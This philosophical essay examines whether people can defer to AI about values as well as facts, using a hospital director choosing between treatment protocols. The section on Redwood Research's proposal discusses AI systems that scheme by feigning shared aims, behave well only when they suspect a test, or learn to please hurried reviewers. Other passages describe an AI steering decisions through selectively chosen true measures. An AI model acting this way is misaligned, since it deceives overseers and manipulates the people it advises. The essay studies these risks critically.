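Article 22 of the GDPR could apply differently to the same AI depending on how a hospital uses it. If the AI assigns each patient to A or B from her medical records and nobody reviews the assignments, each one looks like an automated decision about that patient. Because such a decision uses health data, it would normally require her explicit consent or a law justified by a substantial public interest. If the director instead adopts B for everyone on the AI's recommendation, it is much harder to say that the AI has made a decision about any particular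 patient. Patients might therefore have a right to human intervention when the AI assigns them one at a time, but not when its recommendation has in effect determined the choice for all of them at once.

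## Deferring about ends as well as means

A common proposal for working with AI is that the AI should supply the facts and the human the goals. The director would tell the AI what she wants for her patients, and it would work out which protocol is most likely to achieve that. She could then use an analysis she cannot assess and still, it seems, make the decision herself. The argument runs:

1. Which protocol to adopt depends only on the facts about the protocols and the goals by which one judges them.
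2. The AI supplies only facts, and the director supplies the goals.
3. Whoever supplies the goals decides.
4. So the director decides.

The first premise is plausible if "goals" covers everything she cares about, including how much risk she will accept and what she would refuse to do to a patient. The third premise is true of the traveller who resolves to take the cheapest train on Friday, because he only needs the timetable to find out which train that is. It is false of a director who tells the AI to do "whatever is best for the patients". Every other hospital director has that goal too, and the AI would still have to work out what counts as best.

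The third premise therefore holds only if a person's goals are precise enough to pick out a protocol once the facts are known. Few people already have such goals, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. People also revise their goals as they learn what they can have. A patient may say she wants to live as long as possible, then change her mind when she hears what the last year of treatment would be like.

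### The measure behind "better"

Suppose instead that 90% of patients survive under protocol A, with an average quality of life of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead. Under protocol B, 80% survive, with an average of 0.75.

| | **A** | **B** | **Winner** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival** | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| **Survival × quality of life** | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |

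An AI will report "A is better" if it counts survivors and "B is better" if it multiplies, and its forecasts may be perfect either way. The director could easily mistake either report for a finding about the protocols.

Multiplying isn't more scientific than counting. It treats ten people living at 0.6 as equal to six people in full health, which some people would reject because it makes a sick person's survival count for less. The 0.6 is also partly a value judgement. A researcher can measure how far patients can walk after treatment, but someone has to say how much walking matters. If people who had been through A rated their lives at 0.7, A would score 0.63 and win on both measures.

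### Reporting several measures

The AI could give the director both rows of the table instead of a verdict. This restores much of her choice, because she can see that ten more patients in every hundred die with B, but the survivors are better off. She could also ask how good life after A would have to be for A to score higher on the second measure, which is anything above two-thirds (0.60/0.90). She could then ask former patients whether their lives are better or worse than that, without understanding the analysis behind the survival figures.

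She still has to combine the measures. If she asks the AI for a balanced overall score, it might average the two rows, which gives A 0.72 and B 0.70. This ranking depends on the weights, even though equal weights sound neutral. B would score higher if survival got less than 37.5% of the weight.

If the AI also selects the measures, it can influence her values, just as an adviser who draws up the shortlist can influence which option she chooses. An AI that favoured A could report survival at one month, at one year and among the over-70s, along with the number of deaths avoided. A might do better on all four, and the director might think the case overwhelming, although all four measure much the same thing. The AI could add, truthfully, that B doubles the death rate. An AI that favoured B could say, just as truthfully, that B saves eight-ninths as many patients and improves the survivors' quality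 of life by a quarter.

The director can protect herself by asking patients and nurses what they would want to know, then writing down the measures before she sees any results. She can also ask for plain outcomes, such as how many patients in every hundred die, need dialysis or go home within a month. Her list may omit a harm that nobody at the hospital has thought of. She should therefore also ask where the protocols differ most, whether or not the difference is on her list, though she has to rely on the AI for that answer.

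So the director can make the second premise roughly true, but only with a good deal of work. It isn't true just because she is human and the other party is a computer.

### Asking the adviser what matters

The director may not know how to weigh survival against quality of life, and she could ask the AI about that too. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He is happy to depend on his phone to find a restaurant, but he thinks there would be something wrong with depending on it to learn whether it is morally acceptable to eat a steak there.

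The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that this reaction is puzzling if there are moral facts. We readily defer to people who know more geography than we do. If some moral facts are hard to see, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem just as ordinary. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) finds one answer in McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), which is that we cannot identify the moral experts. We can test a geographer by visiting the places he describes, but we can test a moral adviser only against our own moral reasoning.

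Sliwa replies that we have no independent check on other people's mathematics or eyesight either, and we still take their word. She adds that people who can't check a friend's moral judgement can't check their own either, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer their own. The second point is a good one, because the director's conviction that survival matters most has no better record than the AI's opinion.

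The comparison with mathematics has become weaker since 2012, because software such as Lean can now check proofs independently. No similar check exists for the claim that a life rated 0.6 counts for six-tenths of a healthy one. The director can test the AI's forecasts of deaths against clinical trials, but no trial can measure how bad a death is.

According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to a peer, someone about as likely to be right as oneself. If a colleague who is just as good at arithmetic as the director gets a different total, she has no reason simply to adopt his. On this explanation, deferring to an AI about morality would stop being suspicious if the AI were known to be much better at moral judgment than she is, but this again raises the problem of how she could know that it was.

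### What someone misses by taking a moral answer on trust

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer. But if she believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so, many people feel that she should have made up her own mind.

Hills explains this by what she calls moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. It consists of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. People usually develop these abilities by practice and can't acquire them just by being told the answer. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example of a right action without moral worth was a shopkeeper who gives correct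 change out of self-interest. A shopkeeper who does so only because someone told him it was right may have better motives, but Hills holds that his action lacks moral worth too.

Understanding would be useful to the director even if she did not care about the moral worth of her actions. If the AI tells her that a death is five times as bad as lasting kidney damage, she can use this figure to compare two protocols by the deaths and lasting damage they cause. But unless she knows why the figure is five, she can't work out how to weigh damage that heals after a year, and will have to ask again.

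Sliwa's reply uses the case of Sam, who sees a child drowning and can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his expensive suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. It is appalling that Sam needed to ask, but since he did need to, he was right to ask and to believe the answer. Sliwa thinks it would be odd to worry about whether Sam deserves full moral credit, just as it would be odd to worry about whether a weak swimmer does when he calls a friend to jump in.

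That seems right when other people bear the consequences. If the director would have reached a worse answer by working it out herself, her patients gain very little from her understanding it. Hills also accepts that some people would do better to find a reliable adviser and do as they are told. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that showing moral testimony is less than ideal doesn't show that it is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored it.

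*The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) objects that explanations like Hills's would also count against methods that hardly anyone finds suspicious. Someone who relies on a strong intuition, or who rejects a view because it leads to an absurdity, may not grasp why the right answer is right either.

### Ordinary moral advice

Sliwa's more general defence is that people take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They know his parents would be happy to pay. But they stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Thinking harder on their own might only help them rationalise what they want.

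The director could be in the same position. If A costs the hospital half as much as B, she may find the argument that survival is what counts more convincing than she otherwise would. An adviser with no stake in the budget could correct for this.

Sliwa argues that the disturbing examples have something wrong with them besides the deference. Sam is ignorant of something obvious. In another case, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Sliwa thinks this is unwise because thoughtful people disagree about meat and Eleanor cannot tell who is right. She would be just as unwise to believe one art expert who says a painting is a Monet when equally distinguished experts say it is a fake.

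Hills doubts that such factors explain all of our unease. But even if they do, Sliwa's account gives the director a reason for caution, because people also disagree about how to weigh survival against quality of life. She would need some reason beyond the AI's general good sense to think it was right about this question.

Sliwa also distinguishes relying on someone for a belief, in order to decide for oneself, from having that person decide. Her example is Maria, who has so little confidence in herself that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up as an agent, and that the case would be equally troubling if she deferred to him about clothes and food. If this is right, deferring about a value doesn't necessarily mean handing over the decision. The director could ask the AI how bad life on dialysis is, believe the answer, and still make up her own mind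 about the protocol.

### A duty to avoid doing wrong

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch goes further and argues that deferring about morality is sometimes a duty, because people ought, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose the director thinks she would choose the wrong measure three times in ten and a wiser adviser would do so once in ten. Insisting on her own judgement would triple her risk of wronging her patients.

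Enoch still has to explain why deferring seems fishy. He suggests that moral judgements are often tied to emotions about particular things, such as pity for a patient on dialysis, rather than to a general wish to do whatever is right. Someone who defers may do the right thing without feeling these emotions. He also notes that we are uneasy about relying on any opaque evidence in morality, not just testimony. An AI's unexplained moral verdict would be a clear example.

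One reply is that other things may not be equal. Covaci (2019) argues in *Against Moral Deference* that each time people defer, they miss a chance to practise thinking about what to do. One occasion hardly matters, but repeated deference can stop the ability from developing. If ten years of asking the AI raised the director's own error rate from 30% to 40%, she would be a worse judge when the AI was unavailable or began to give bad advice.

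Enoch could answer that the risk of wrongdoing includes future wrongdoing. The director should then defer when a mistake would be serious, and practise on questions where little depends on the answer. That seems a sensible policy, but she could adopt it only if she had grounds for the figure of one in ten, and it is hard to see what those grounds would be for the AI's moral judgement.

She may have better advisers on this question than the AI. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa criticises Hills for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. People who have lived for years on dialysis know something about it that the director does not, and the AI has only read about it. If the hospital could offer both protocols, it could also let each patient choose. Raz's exception for matters that people have reason to decide for themselves fits this choice much better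 than the choice of implant or antibiotic.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed much broader deference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, as Pablo, Leo and MichaelA explain in *Principle of epistemic deference*.

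This is Hardwig's argument on the largest possible scale, and like his, it supports adopting an adviser's beliefs but not following its recommendations. A superintelligence could know exactly how many people each protocol would kill and not care about those deaths. The argument also assumes that the system says what it believes.

The principle covers ends only if moral opinions can be true. If they can, a superintelligence might be more likely than people to hold true ones, though being better at physics would not guarantee that. If they can't, the principle applies only to facts, and people would need some other reason to adopt a superintelligence's goals.

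### Letting AI run the strategy

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a form of deference that would leave some ends to humans. AI systems would do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and choosing the strategy. Humans would keep control of long-run choices that depend heavily on values, such as how Earth should be governed. Redwood considers this mainly for a developer with very little time. It says that deferring in this way would carry huge risks and that it would much prefer to have more time.

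The AI systems would have to meet demanding conditions:

- They must not be scheming, which here means pretending to share people's aims while pursuing others.
- They must be corrigible, so they obey and are honest with the people in charge, and let those people correct them or shut them down.
- They must really try to do well on long and confusing tasks where nobody can check the result.
- They must have good judgement about questions on which they get little or no feedback.
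- They must keep all these qualities through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

The post's rough target is a system about as capable and wise as the top human experts, and as well-meaning as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. It need not be perfect, because its first job would be to improve itself and its successors. Redwood hopes that a good enough initial system would lead to steadily better ones, but is unsure how good it would have to be.

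The third condition is the hardest to test, since by definition nobody can check the work. Redwood suggests using substitute tasks that people can check. For example, testers could ask an AI to reproduce finished but unpublished research, or to make progress in a field that humans know well but that was left out of the AI's training data, such as string theory.

Testers could also study the effect of weaker supervision. Suppose they train one copy of a system with reviewers who spend an hour on each piece of work, and another with reviewers who spend a day. Experts then spend a month judging a sample from each. If the first copy's work is sound 80% of the time and the second's 81%, the quality of supervision seems to make little difference, which is some reason to hope the system will also do well where nobody can supervise it. If the figures are 50% and 80%, the first copy has probably learned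 to satisfy hurried reviewers, and the second may have learned to satisfy slightly less hurried ones.

Redwood does not expect such tests to provide a high level of assurance. The tests also depend on someone having already ruled out scheming, since a scheming system could behave well whenever it suspected a test. In subjects such as philosophy, even a month of expert attention may not produce a reliable grade. Developers who train a system on human judgements in such subjects may get one that only imitates those judgements, including the mistakes.

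Some of the post's questions about means can't be answered without deciding what matters, and the post doesn't claim otherwise. Examples include how persuasive an AI should be when it lobbies a government, and whether it should do something morally dubious that would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

The choice of strategy can also settle the long-run questions before people get to them. Suppose the AI systems reduce the risk of war by giving one country an overwhelming military lead. People might later hold a free debate about how Earth should be governed, but that country could ignore the result. Redwood wants the AI systems to preserve people's options, which would rule out the clearest cases of this. It is less clear what the AI systems should do when every available strategy prevents some future that somebody wants.

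The post says it is unclear whether keeping the final strategic choices for humans would notably lower the standard the AI systems have to meet. That is plausible, because people who could choose only among plans they did not understand would have nearly handed the decisions to the AI systems anyway.

### Handing over the ends

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for deferring to AI systems about ends as well as means. The pseudonymous author wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that published it in its newsletter. He or she argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, much cleverer and much quicker, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid the terrible moral mistakes that almost every past society made. The author concludes that most high-stakes decisions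 should eventually go to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to. People should hand over these decisions only after they have strong evidence that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy, consistent, unwilling to fix their present values for ever, and successful at lower-stakes decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts to discover, the AI should act like a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. But nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection, so nobody could check the AI's estimate of the seats either.

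An obvious objection is that this would disenfranchise humanity. The essay replies that most future minds may be digital, and that keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more minds, and more seriously. It also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. It further argues that a share in decisions may be valuable mainly because it leads to good ones. We don't let children vote, and we don't think people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. Even if being disenfranchised is bad in itself, the essay holds that the good at stake could easily outweigh it.

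The reply about digital minds may support giving them votes, if they can suffer and have interests. But voters need not be wise or reflective, and digital voters might just vote for their own interests. The essay instead proposes handing decisions to a few carefully tested systems because of their competence, and the case for that would be the same if they felt nothing.

The compromise is more promising, because it divides decisions by whom they affect rather than by whether they concern means or ends. But it would protect people only if the AI systems kept the bargain after becoming far more powerful than the humans they made it with. The size of the stakes is also a reason against deferring as well as for it, because an AI powerful enough to fill galaxies with happy lives could fill them with something terrible if its values were slightly wrong.

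Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a human veto would help, and compares it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. This is a good argument about means. The beginner and Carlsen both want to win, and thousands of games have shown who is better at it. But if the beginner would rather lose an interesting game than win a dull one, Carlsen's skill doesn't show that he should overrule her. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could probably recognise good arguments, but they disagree about the conclusions, so it is unclear how they would tell which conclusions are right.

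### How much the distinction can bear

Anyone who wants to defer to an AI about ends has to show that some answers about ends are better than others, that the AI is more likely to find the better ones, and that people could know this without already having the answers. They must also show that getting a better answer matters more than reaching one's own. This last claim is easiest to defend when a person is choosing for others, as the director is, and hardest when people are choosing how to live their own lives.

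Those who want humans to decide the ends have to show that people can state their ends precisely enough before the AI starts work, and that its advice won't change those ends without people noticing or leave people unable to pursue them. The director can come fairly close to meeting these conditions with two protocols and a dozen outcomes. A government that asked an AI for a fifty-year strategy could not, because it would be unable to list the outcomes.

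The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of claim need different checks. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to believe that 90% of patients will survive under A, but not that survival is the right thing to count. As the results on delegating to an agent with different values showed, even perfect forecasts won't make up for the wrong weights.

When a single recommendation combines forecasts with value judgements, the director can try to separate them. She could give the AI the same records in several fresh sessions and change only the instructions about what matters, for example by telling it to rate life after A at 0.7 instead of 0.6. If its survival forecasts stay the same but its recommendation switches from B to A, she has found a value judgement that settles the choice, and she can ask her patients about it. If the forecasts change too, the AI may be adjusting them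 to suit the values it was given, and she should trust neither the forecasts nor the recommendation.
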